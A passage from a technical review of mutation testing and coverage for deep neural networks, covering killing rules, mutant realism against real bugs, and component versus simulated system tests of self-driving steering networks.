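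The flaw may already have appeared in the first study of the rule. For one CIFAR-10 network, Jahangirova and Tonella report a mutation score of 65% for a random 5% of the test images and 57% for a random half, although they write that the half always scored higher.

### Testing one input at a time

Kim and colleagues restore monotonicity by applying statistics to each image separately. They count how many of the 20 original networks and the 20 mutated ones get an image right, then use *Fisher's exact test* to calculate how likely such a difference would be by chance. In their example, 17 of the originals are right and 11 of the mutants:

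| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 3 |
| Mutant | 11 | 9 |

If the mutation made no difference, the 28 right answers would be spread over the 40 networks at random. The probability of exactly this table is:

```
C(20, 17) × C(20, 11) / C(40, 28) = 0.034
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value also includes the probability of every other table that is at least as unlikely, which brings it to 0.082. This is above 0.05, so the image does not kill the mutant. With 18 correct originals instead of 17, p would be 0.031 and the image would kill the mutant.

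A test set kills the mutant if it contains at least one such *killing input*, so adding tests can never undo a kill. Because one image is enough, many test sets may get the same score. Kim and colleagues therefore also count the killing inputs, and a tester can require more than one before considering a mutant killed.

Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the new rule in experiments, and it may bring back false kills. Suppose a test set contains 100 images that the network gets right in only about half of its training runs, and each has a 2% probability of being a killing input by chance. If the images are independent, the probability of at least one false kill is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, even for unchanged code. Kim and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. The usual correction divides the limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which would violate monotonicity again. An image with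 p = 0.0004 would kill a mutant in a set of 100 tests, where the limit is 0.0005, but not in a set of 1,000. Requiring several killing inputs would preserve monotonicity, but the tester would have to decide how many.

### Equivalent and trivial mutants

Testers can sometimes prove that a changed line of code is an equivalent mutant, but for a network they usually have to infer equivalence from their tests' failure to kill the mutant. Jahangirova and Tonella call a mutant likely equivalent if their largest test set doesn't kill it. Such mutants don't help testers tell good tests from bad ones, and neither do *trivial* mutants, which any test set kills, even a small or easy one.

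The setting often decides which kind a mutant is. These are the lowest settings they tried at which mutants of the steering network became killable and then trivial:

| Change | Killable from | Trivial from |
|---|---|---|
| Delete training images of all kinds | 25% | 90% |
| Delete images with nearly straight steering | 50% | 80% |
| Give those images random wrong labels | 25% | 50% |
| Block neurons after training | 0.5% | 5% |
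| Shuffle neurons' incoming weights after training | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Deleting 10% of the training images had no detectable effect on steering. The tests may be too weak, or the network may drive just as well without those images, and the mutation score can't be used to tell which. Three of the study's 20 operators, including one that shuffles the order of the training data, never produced a killable mutant on any network. Jahangirova and Tonella point out that such operators can serve as metamorphic relations, since they describe changes that should not affect the network's behaviour.

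Humbatova and colleagues measure triviality with a *killing probability* for each image, which is the share of paired training runs in which the original network gets the image right and the mutant gets it wrong. A mutant is trivial if this probability averages at least 90% over the training images. Nine mutants of the steering network were trivial. Eight of them came from changing the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce.

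One DeepCrime operator deletes training images from the less common classes. For steering, the classes are left, nearly straight and right. Even the training images, used as tests, killed none of the resulting steering mutants, and the paper does not explain why. A team worried about missing data for sharp bends could not rely on this operator to check its tests.

Ahmed and Makedonski use the same probabilities to rate how hard each mutant is to kill:

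```
resistance = (1 - average killing probability of the mutant)
             × (1 - average share of all mutants that its killing tests kill)
```

The second average gives more weight to tests that kill the mutant more often. A mutant scores high if few tests kill it and those tests rarely kill other mutants. Testers still need to remove equivalent mutants separately, because even an unchanged copy of the network has some killing probability. If the network gets an image right in half of its training runs, the original will be right and the copy wrong in about 25% of pairs of runs.

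A tester also learns less from a surviving mutant of a neural network than from one of ordinary code. In the braking rule, the mutant with "gap <= 20" showed that a test at exactly 20 metres was needed. Jahangirova and Tonella acknowledge that a mutant with a different layer or activation function does not show which images to add.

### Missed and ghost objects

Object detectors need a different way of comparing outputs, because each image produces a whole list of boxes and labels. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, developed one for robots. Their mutants have dropout switched on while the detector is running, which disables random neurons or blocks of neighbouring neurons and imitates an uncertain network. They compare each detection by the original with those of the mutant:

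- A *match* is a pair of detections with the same label whose boxes have an intersection over union above 0.5.
- A *miss* is a detection by the original that has no match in the mutant's output.
- A *ghost* is a detection by the mutant that has no match in the original's output.

The scores are then:

```
miss score     = misses / (misses + matches)
ghost score    = ghosts / (misses + matches + ghosts)
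combined score = (misses + ghosts) / (misses + matches + ghosts)
```

Suppose the original detects a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian. The mutant detects the same car, labels the cyclist as a pedestrian and fails to detect the real pedestrian. That makes one match, two misses and one ghost, because the wrong label counts as both a miss and a ghost. The miss score is 2/3, the ghost score 1/4 and the combined score 3/4.

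Lu and colleagues tried this on eight detectors for stickers on laptops, laptop screws and human faces. On both face detectors, a conventional score, which counts a mutant as killed if at least one image kills it, was 100% for every test set and so could not distinguish between the test sets. For one of these detectors, the miss score was 0.50 on images with one to three faces, 0.32 with four to nine, and 0.19 with ten or more. They conclude that images with fewer faces are better at revealing failures caused by uncertainty.

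The scores clearly separate the test sets, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a better set. The scores are failure rates, so adding an image on which every object matches lowers them, even though the larger set still exposes every miss that the smaller one did. They also give every object the same weight. If a mutant detected 20 parked cars but missed the one pedestrian crossing the road, its miss score would be only 1/21, or about 5%.

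## Whether mutants resemble real faults

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted changes also catch developers' real mistakes. For ordinary programs, this assumption rests on two hypotheses from the 1970s. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes imitate their mistakes well. The *coupling effect hypothesis* holds that tests that detect all the simple errors in a program also detect most of the complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites studies of Java projects and of Google's production software in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs. There is much less evidence for neural networks, and it is more recent.

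### Do the hypotheses carry over?

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) compares training a network to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then changes the code until it passes. In this comparison, the training images and their labels are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained network is the program. Giving some images wrong labels therefore changes the tests, whereas mutation testing should change only the program. Panichella and Liem conclude that only changes to a trained network clearly count as mutations.

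This objection is partly about definitions. A tester who makes mutants by changing training labels leaves the separate test images unchanged and still uses them to check whether the mutants can be distinguished from the original.

Their objections to the two hypotheses are harder to answer. "Nearly correct" has no clear meaning for a network, because nobody has a correct version to compare it with. Developers avoid a perfect score on the training data, since it suggests that the network has memorised the examples. The "programmer" that sets the weights is an algorithm that never duplicates a layer or swaps an activation function during training, so some changes to trained networks don't correspond to mistakes that either a developer or the algorithm makes.

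People make mistakes when they collect data, but these are often not small, and no single image reveals them. For the toy steering network, leaving out every sunny day could mean omitting thousands of recordings. Yet the resulting network and one that steers correctly on image C differ in only one weight, which is −20 in the first and 0 in the second. The size of the fault therefore depends on whether we count missing images or wrong weights.

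The coupling effect hypothesis has a similar problem, because it depends on distinguishing simple changes from complex ones. Blocking h2 and blocking h3 each affect one neuron, but blocking h2 stops the toy network from ever steering right, while blocking h3 changes nothing on an overcast day. Retraining unchanged code can change every weight, although it isn't a mutation. Panichella and Liem add that developers often replace a network with a newly trained one instead of editing it, so black-box testing may make more sense.

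DeepCrime partly addresses these objections. Humbatova and colleagues derived its operators from mistakes developers had reported, so at least the individual changes are realistic, but this doesn't show that the mutants fail on the same inputs as networks with real bugs. Each DeepCrime mutant also contains only one change, while real bugs often occur together. One of the programs that Ahmed and colleagues later studied contained six mistakes, including two wrong activation functions and a wrong loss function.

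### Eighty-six real bugs

To compare mutants with real bugs, researchers need bugs they can reproduce, and these are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite Morovati and colleagues, who could reproduce only 3.48% of the deep learning faults they examined on GitHub and 2.93% of those on Stack Overflow. Jahangirova and colleagues could reproduce only about half of the faults even in published collections.

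Ahmed and colleagues started with seven public datasets and kept 86 bugs from four of them. They left out bugs that crashed the program, lacked test data or involved anything other than classification. For each bug, they trained the buggy program, the fixed program and mutants of the fixed program, five times each. DeepCrime made a median of 153 mutants per bug before training. DeepMutation++ made mutants by changing the trained networks, with medians of 30 and 16 per bug under two groups of settings.

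They compared mutants with bugs using DeepCrime's killing probability for each test input, with the fixed network as the original. Here M(t) is this probability for the mutant and B(t) is the same probability for the real bug:

```
coupling = sum over t of min(M(t), B(t)) / sum over t of M(t)
overlap  = sum over t of min(M(t), B(t)) / sum over t of max(M(t), B(t))
```

Suppose a traffic sign network has ten test images, and five training runs give these probabilities:

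| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Bug | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Coupling is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9, and overlap is 1.8/6.2 = 0.29. Because coupling is high, images that kill the mutant usually expose the bug as well, so a tester who adds such images will probably catch the bug. Because overlap is low, the mutant reproduces only a small part of the bug's behaviour. It causes no failures on images 4 to 8, where the bug does. Evaluating a network-repair program on this mutant would therefore test it on a much milder problem than the real bug.

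High coupling can also be trivial. If the bug made the network fail on all ten images in every run, every mutant that at least one image could kill would have a coupling of 1. The mutant in the table would then have an overlap of only 2/10 = 0.2.

The last two columns of this table count the bugs for which DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median:

| Dataset | Source of the bugs | Bugs used | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
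|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | training data | 19 of 23 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | training code | 25 of 58 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | training code | 18 of 40 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | training code | 24 of 100 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | | 86 of 221 | 56 | 64 |

Mutants made before training were more realistic than mutants made afterwards for most bugs, but even they were not very realistic. Most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The best operators in DeepMutation++ reached a coupling of about 0.5 and an overlap just below 0.2.

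The totals of 56 and 64 slightly exaggerate the difference, because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for DeepCrime. For at least four bugs, all the medians appear to have been zero, mostly because the networks and nearly all their mutants classified very easy test data perfectly. The team's significance tests don't depend on this rule, and they clearly favour DeepCrime (p < 0.001 in every comparison with DeepMutation++). But the tests assume that the 86 bugs are independent, and some look like duplicates. For example, DeepFD and DeepLocalize both list a six-layer network with the wrong activation and loss functions, trained on data about 712 Titanic passengers.

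DeepMutation++'s low overlap may also come partly from a filter that keeps only mutants retaining at least 90% of the original model's accuracy. If the original model gets 100 images right in every run, such a mutant can fail on at most 10 of them. Its overlap with a bug that causes 50 failures therefore can't exceed 10/50 = 0.2, even if the change imitates the bug perfectly.

### How much overlap comes from chance?

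Some images are so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any change to the network makes it fail on them. A mutant and a real bug can both cause failures on these images without having anything else in common. The 86-bug study had no control group for this, such as networks retrained from unchanged code with different random seeds.

A later experiment by the same researchers did include a control. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a network to predict how DeepCrime's mutations would change another network's weights. As a control, they changed the weights by the same amount in random directions. These are the median overlaps with 12 real bugs:

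| Mutants | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between TensorMutation and DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The team did not test DeepCrime against the random changes, but their medians are so close that DeepCrime's overlap may not be due to its realistic operators. With only 12 bugs, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

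The result for one operator adds to this doubt. In the 86-bug study, removing the validation set, which developers use to monitor training, was among the three operators with the highest coupling. But when the team built TensorMutation, they found that this change left the weights exactly the same for 13 of the 17 networks to which it applied. An operator that usually has no effect on the weights is unlikely to be one of the most realistic, so much of its measured coupling may have come from random variation between trainings.

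Some real bugs are also more severe than the mutants. For four of the defect4ML bugs, the real fault had roughly 4 to 120 times the total killing probability of DeepCrime's mutants. The team suspects that developers are more likely to notice and report bugs with visible effects. If so, these collections contain few of the subtle faults that would get past a car company's ordinary checks, and mild mutants might resemble those faults more than they resemble the bugs in the study.

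### No steering network

The study excluded regression, the prediction of a number such as a steering angle, so none of the 86 bugs comes from a steering network. The closest are three bugs in networks of 12 or 13 layers that classify German traffic signs: two involve wrong activation functions, and the third is an unsuitable setting of the procedure that updates the weights. Many of the other networks are much smaller, including some trained on 13 examples.

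The 19 data bugs are even further from driving. They are duplicates, outliers, inconsistencies and missing values (empty cells) in tables about things like films, restaurants and Airbnb listings. None is a gap in the situations covered, such as a lack of sunny days or foggy roads, which would worry a tester of a driving network most. Both programs' mutants also resembled the data bugs less than the code bugs. For CleanML, overlap stayed below 0.4 even for the best mutants.

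DeepCrime can delete training images, so it can make mutants closer to this kind of fault. But these 86 bugs don't show that tests killing such a mutant would reveal a real gap in a car's training data.

### What the score predicts

*TEASMA* checks whether a mutation score predicts how many faults a test set detects. It reports that scores from mutants made after training predict this accurately, as do input distribution coverage and the distance-based version of surprise coverage. According to Kim and colleagues, the class-based mutation score had the strongest correlation with the fault detection rate.

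This need not conflict with the 86-bug study, in which mutants made after training were the less realistic kind, because *TEASMA* defines a fault as a group of similar mispredicted inputs, not as a mistake in code or data. If a traffic sign network's failures form ten such groups and a test set contains images from eight, the detection rate is 80%. A varied test set is likely to reach more groups and to kill mutants in more classes, so the mutation score can predict the detection rate well even if no mutant behaves like a real bug.

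This may be good enough for a team that wants to know whether its test images cover the network's known kinds of failure. But as with coverage, a correlation across test sets of different sizes would be partly due to their size.

*Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes DeepMetis, which enlarges a test set by searching for inputs that raise its mutation score. Because the search targets the score, an increase shows mainly that the search works, as with DeepXplore and neuron coverage. Whether the new inputs would expose real faults depends on the coupling between mutants and real faults, which Ahmed and colleagues measured on existing test data, not on generated images.

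Under the new-error rule, an image kills a mutant only if the original network gets it right. The added images therefore reveal no new failures in the current network, but they may catch a fault that a later change to the data or code introduces. This is valuable to a team that regularly retrains its driving network, provided that people check that the generated images are valid.

### The cost of realism

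The more realistic mutants take far more computing time. *TEASMA* reports a comparison in which DeepCrime needed 123 hours for one small digit-recognition network. According to Ahmed and colleagues, DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes in the same comparison, so DeepCrime took more than 150 times as long. On a larger network, the time needed could be prohibitive. If one training run took a day, training 153 mutants five times each would take 765 machine-days.

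MuFF, a program by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, changes trained networks by inhibiting weights or neurons and automatically checks that the mutants are stable. Ahmed and colleagues report that it generates mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime but is slightly less sensitive to test quality, whereas Kim and colleagues report that it is more sensitive. Neither group's results show whether MuFF's mutants resemble real bugs, and the 86-bug study excluded MuFF because it had only two operators and no peer-reviewed paper.

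Making fewer mutants also saves time. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski, Dapaah and Grabowski used three of the bug datasets to find which operator settings often produce mutants that are both realistic and hard to kill. They kept a group of settings if at least a quarter of its mutants were at or above the median on both measures. On the fourth dataset, defect4ML, this reduced the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194.

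The median quality hardly changed. The share of mutants that were good on both measures rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, but their number fell from about 1,090 to 580. Deleting the same number of mutants at random would have left about 480 good ones, so the selection helps, but most of the saving comes from making fewer mutants. The study also found that realism and resistance to killing vary largely independently, which helps explain the low share of good mutants. A mutant that is hard to kill may therefore behave nothing like a real bug.

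Fully testing fewer mutants also reduces computation. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) presents a method that runs each mutant on a tiny sample of the test data, such as 0.1%. The method treats the mutant's outputs as a signal and uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, to produce a signature for the mutant. It then groups mutants with similar signatures, fully tests one from each group, and applies the result to the rest of that group.

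Grouping mutants cut testing time on larger networks by 28.38% on average and changed the mutation score by only 0.72%. Choosing mutants at random was 1.28 times faster, but its error was nearly 12 times as large. The method can group mutants only after all of them have been created, so it does not avoid the retraining that makes DeepCrime slow.

TensorMutation avoids a separate training run for each new mutant by predicting the changed weights directly. Training the predictor took 19,161 pairs of original and mutated networks, but a team can reuse it on other networks. So far it works only on fully connected classifiers and covers 11 of DeepCrime's 24 operators, and none of those 11 changes the training data. It therefore can't yet mutate a convolutional steering network like PilotNet, or imitate a gap in such a network's training recordings.

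## From component tests to vehicle behaviour

Most experiments on coverage and mutation are *component tests*, which run a network alone on stored images. In a *system test*, the whole driving system controls a vehicle, in simulation or on the road, so every output affects what the camera records next. The network's outputs can't change stored images. A network can therefore make large errors in a component test and still drive safely, or make small errors and leave the lane.

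### A brief large error and a constant small one

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a straight road, has a wheelbase of 2.5 metres, and runs its steering network 20 times a second. An error at the front wheels turns the car, which then moves sideways because it points in the wrong direction. For a constant steering error in radians:

```
heading error  = speed × steering error × time / wheelbase
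sideways drift = speed² × steering error × time² / (2 × wheelbase)
```

An error of 0.5 degrees is 0.0087 radians, so the drift is 0.17 metres after one second and nine times as much after three.

An error of 10 degrees that lasts for one frame (0.05 seconds) leaves the car pointing 2 degrees off course. If the network then steers back by 1 degree for the next ten frames, the car is straight again and only 10 centimetres to one side. These are the drifts in metres:

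| Time | 10° for one frame, then corrected | 10° for one frame, never corrected | 0.5° on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 s | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2 s | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 s | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.57 |

A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so the constant error takes it over the line after just over two seconds. Yet on 60 recorded frames, the mean squared error is 1.67 for the brief error and only 0.25 for the constant one, so a tester who ranked the networks by this measure would prefer the one that leaves the lane.

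The mean absolute error would reverse the ranking in this case, but it ignores the direction of each error. If the 0.5-degree error switched between left and right on every frame, both averages would stay the same, but the car would drift about 3 centimetres in three seconds instead of 1.57 metres.

The last column assumes that the network doesn't react to the drift. A network that steers back by 1 degree for every metre off centre would cancel the error half a metre from the centre. If it steered back by only 0.4 degrees per metre, it would cancel the error at 1.25 metres, which is over the line. Ordinary recordings hardly test this reaction because the human driver stayed near the centre. Bojarski and colleagues added shifted frames to their training data for the same reason.

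### Recorded images against simulated drives

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They ran two public steering networks from the Udacity competition, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The extended study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios, enough to include every possible pair of values for 32 scenario attributes. Projection coverage with k = 2 has the same goal.

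For the component test, the simulator produced a sequence of images and calculated the correct steering angles from the road's path. A network passed if its mean absolute error over the scenario was below 2.5 degrees. For the system test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if it stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Scenarios | Passed both | Failed both | Passed component test only | Passed system test only | Disagreement |
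|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 2019 | 50 | 4 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 44% |
| Chauffeur, 2019 | 50 | 9 | 24 | 17 | 0 | 34% |
| Autumn, 2021 | 90 | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur, 2021 | 90 | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda, 2021 | 90 | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the component test was too optimistic. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. The component test was too pessimistic in only two scenarios. Both were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

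In the 2021 study, passing the component test was very weak evidence of safe driving. The networks failed 83% of all system tests, and 77% of those for which they had passed the component test. Failing the component test was more informative, since the networks also failed the system test in 74 of the 76 scenarios where this happened. This is consistent with the example of the brief error, because the study averaged errors over whole scenarios, and a single bad frame would hardly change the average.

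The exact rates depend on the scenarios and the pass marks. Chauffeur failed the component test in 48% of scenarios in the first study and 17% in the second. The 2.5-degree limit comes from a calculation in which a car at 30 km/h drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds, which fits a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. If the front wheels stayed 2.5 degrees off, a car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase would drift about 4.4 metres in that time. The limit may therefore have been too lenient, which would make component tests look worse than they are, though Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it did not change their conclusions.

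They also looked for conditions under which a tester could skip the simulation. An algorithm searched the results for rules, such as "the two tests agree on curved roads", and the team ran more scenarios to check each one. The whole study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule for predicting agreement, which covered Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside, was right only 71% of the time. For Autumn on curved roads, the two tests disagreed in 95% of scenarios, so a component test of that network is a poor substitute for simulated driving on those roads.

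### How far to trust the simulator

A simulated drive is only useful evidence if the network reacts to simulated images much as it would to real ones. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles. The average error differed between simulated and real images by 0.7 degrees for the Autumn network, 0.6 for Komanda and 2.0 for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. That conclusion seems too strong for Chauffeur, because 2 degrees is most of the 2.5 degrees allowed in the component test.

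The real video also contained only sunny weather, so the comparison was limited to sunny scenes, while the main experiment added rain, snow and fog. The comparison therefore can't show whether a lane departure in simulated fog is due to the network's weakness in fog or to unrealistic fog.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella replicated this work, reconsidered several of its assumptions and extended it to a physical radio-controlled car. They used a neural network to make simulated images resemble real ones, which brought the steering networks' predictions close to those on real data. They also reached a more favourable conclusion about component tests. Failures in these tests were in line with system failures, in simulation and on the physical car, when they considered the place just before a failure and used similar-looking images and accurate labels.

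The two results may be compatible. An average over a whole scenario can hide the few seconds in which the car starts to go wrong, while images from just before the failure focus on them. However, a tester usually learns when those seconds occur from a system test. The replication therefore supports using component tests to help explain a known failure more than it supports using them to replace system tests.

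Small cars make physical experiments affordable. The Donkey Car, a platform with 1:16-scale cars, comes with a simulator that models the same vehicle, so *Mind the Gap!* (2021) uses it to compare virtual and physical testing. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for three lane-keeping networks, the distribution of steering angles in this simulator was statistically indistinguishable from that on the real car. This is encouraging, but two drives can have the same steering angles in a different order, and one may stay in its lane while the other doesn't. A 1:16-scale car also can't show how a full-sized car behaves on a wet motorway.

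### What DriveFuzz found

System tests need their own way of deciding which scenarios to run. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and looking for misbehaviour. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, applied it to complete driving systems with a program called DriveFuzz, which works as follows:

1. Start with a map, a starting point and a destination in the CARLA simulator.
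2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle.
3. Run several versions of the scenario with different positions, speeds or weather.
4. Report any collision, traffic violation or unjustified stop of more than 60 seconds.
5. If there is none, keep the version with the worst driving and return to step 2.

```
driving score = -(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns
                  + oversteers + understeers + c / minimum distance)
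```

The minimum distance is how close the car came to another road user, and c sets how much this distance affects the score. With c = 1, a drive with two hard brakings, one hard turn and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres scores −5. A drive with the same manoeuvres but a minimum distance of 2 metres scores −3.5, so DriveFuzz would keep the first drive.

The team found 17 new bugs in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and 13 in a simpler system supplied with CARLA. Some involved several stages of the driving system. In one, Autoware's perception stage measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planning stage also treated the car as a point. When the car turned at a junction, its bumper hit an obstacle that the perception stage had detected correctly. A test of the object detector alone would probably have missed this bug.

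Code coverage was of little help in finding such problems. When the team ran DriveFuzz on Autoware for six hours, code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, while collisions and speeding continued to appear. A tester who stopped when coverage levelled off would have missed these later failures. The low figure itself means little, because the unexecuted code included graphics, user-interface code and unused alternative controllers.

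However, repeated failures can come from the same fault. In a separate experiment, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours in six hours with the driving score and 10 without it, but three bugs caused all 19. The experiment also began with a scenario known to expose one of those bugs. This is good evidence that the score helps DriveFuzz find failures faster, but weaker evidence that it helps find more faults.

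The driving score also gives testers no goals to complete, so they can't use it to decide when to stop testing. It can miss dangerous behaviour too. Kim, Jeon and colleagues give the example of a fake lane painted on the road. A car that followed it smoothly onto the pavement could get a good driving score, although the separate check for leaving the lane might still detect the problem.

DriveFuzz also found three bugs in CARLA. The simulator did not always apply steering commands properly, one map listed a blocked dead end as a usable lane, and repeated runs occasionally gave different results. The steering bug made Autoware crash into a building even though Autoware kept increasing its steering in the right direction, so a tester who did not examine the commands would have blamed Autoware.

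### Counting situations

*Situation coverage* measures what share of the situations the software could face is included in the tests, and it gives the tester a list of goals. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tried it on a simple simulated car controlled by hand-written rules, with no neural network. The car had to find a target on a map without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason.

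They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. They divided each distance into six ranges, which gave 6³ = 216 situations. One program generated random maps and ran only those that covered a new situation. For comparison, a second program ran every map it generated, using the same computing time.

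| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Situation coverage | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found, out of seven | 7 | 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |
| Average number of faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Doubling the coverage therefore made little difference to fault detection. Even the small advantage of the guided maps may come from longer drives, since those maps tended to place the target further from the start. The two faults with the largest gains appeared only while overtaking, which is more likely on a long drive.

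In another experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied the testing effort so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%. Coverage correlated weakly with the share of runs that found a fault, accounting for about 17% of the variation in a straight-line fit (r² = 0.1681).

The experiment was not a very fair test of the idea, though. About a third of runs had accidents even without a planted fault, so some of the faults counted as found had probably not caused the accident. The seven faults were also easy to find, which left little room for improvement over random maps. Hawkins and Alexander think that situation coverage would help more with mature software and subtler faults, but they did not test this. The choice of situations also matters, since coverage based on three distances does not account for fog, cyclists or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

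### Using mutants to judge the driving

A system test needs an oracle too, and checking only for collisions misses a lot of bad driving. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) collected 126 measures from research on human drivers and checked which ones agreed with people's judgements of how well autonomous vehicles drove. In the keynote talk *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Jahangirova explains that the team then used mutation testing to turn the best measures into oracles.

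Testers can use mutants to help decide what counts as a failure, rather than to measure the tests. Suppose that on the original network's drives the car never strays more than 0.3 metres from its usual position in the lane, while on most mutants' drives it strays at least 0.5 metres. A limit of 0.4 metres would then separate normal driving from most of the mutants.

Such an oracle has the advantage of evaluating the whole drive instead of the angle on each image. But its limits depend on the mutants. If real faults make the car brake late while the mutants make it weave, an oracle fitted to the mutants may miss the late braking. The study of 86 real bugs doesn't show whether mutants are realistic enough for this, because it included no steering network.

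### Safety-aware mutation

A tester can create mutants of a complete driving system without changing a network, by altering the messages that one part of the software sends to another. *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proposes separate scores for whether the tests trigger an alteration and whether they detect it. Suppose a tester defines ten alterations, and the tests trigger eight and detect six. Then 80% of the alterations took place, and the *covered mutation score* is 6/8 = 75%. A low percentage of triggered alterations suggests missing scenarios, while a low covered mutation score points to a weak oracle or to inputs that don't bring the system into the right state.

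*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) applies a similar idea to driving and uses hazard analysis to choose the alterations. Engineers first write safety constraints, such as that the car must not proceed when it is uncertain whether its path is safe. They then list *unsafe control actions*, module outputs that could violate a constraint, and look for their causes. For example, the planning stage might keep the car's speed constant because perception failed to report the vehicle ahead. The corresponding mutant deletes that vehicle from the messages from perception to planning, perhaps only between seconds 2 and 3 of the drive.

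Killing rules for networks compare outputs or accuracies. Shin instead proposes two levels:

- A test *weakly kills* a mutant if the steering, throttle or braking commands change but the safety outcome does not.
- A test *strongly kills* a mutant if the mutant violates a safety constraint that the original system respected.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 16 metres to stop. The original system brakes as soon as it detects a stopped vehicle, and the mutant hides that vehicle for one second, during which the car covers 15 metres:

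| Scenario | Original | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | drives on | drives on | survives |
| Vehicle 60 m ahead | stops 44 m away | stops 29 m away | weakly killed |
| Vehicle 25 m ahead | stops 9 m away | collides | strongly killed |

A test set with only the first two scenarios would be inadequate under this rule. The weak kill shows the tester what to change, since moving the vehicle closer turns it into a strong kill. This is much more specific guidance than a tester gets from a surviving mutant with a different activation function.

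Shin suggests treating a mutant as approximately equivalent if no test even weakly kills it. However, if the empty road were the only test, this mutant would count as equivalent, and the poor test set would not be penalised for missing it. Conversely, if a separate emergency brake always compensated for the missing vehicle, the mutant would change the commands but could never cause a crash, so no test set could satisfy the rule.

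The CARLA simulator can give different results when the same system repeats the same scenario, so any small difference in the commands would look like a weak kill. Retraining unchanged code causes a similar problem for network mutants, and Shin likewise suggests repeated runs and statistical limits.

All of this is still a proposal, and Shin reports no experiment. Shin names the coupling effect as an open question, since nobody knows whether tests that kill such mutants also reveal real faults in the interaction between modules. Answering this question would require a public collection of real driving-system faults, which Shin says the field urgently needs.

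### From small networks to current vehicles

The steering networks in these studies are small and have a narrow task. Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda take images from one front camera and return a steering angle, but they can't brake or accelerate. Their Udacity training data contain 33,808 images at 20 frames per second, or about 28 minutes of driving. Waymo's system, by comparison, combines several kinds of sensor, predicts traffic and plans the car's whole path. Hyundai's segmentation network was closer to industrial use than the Udacity competition networks, but it performed only one perception task.

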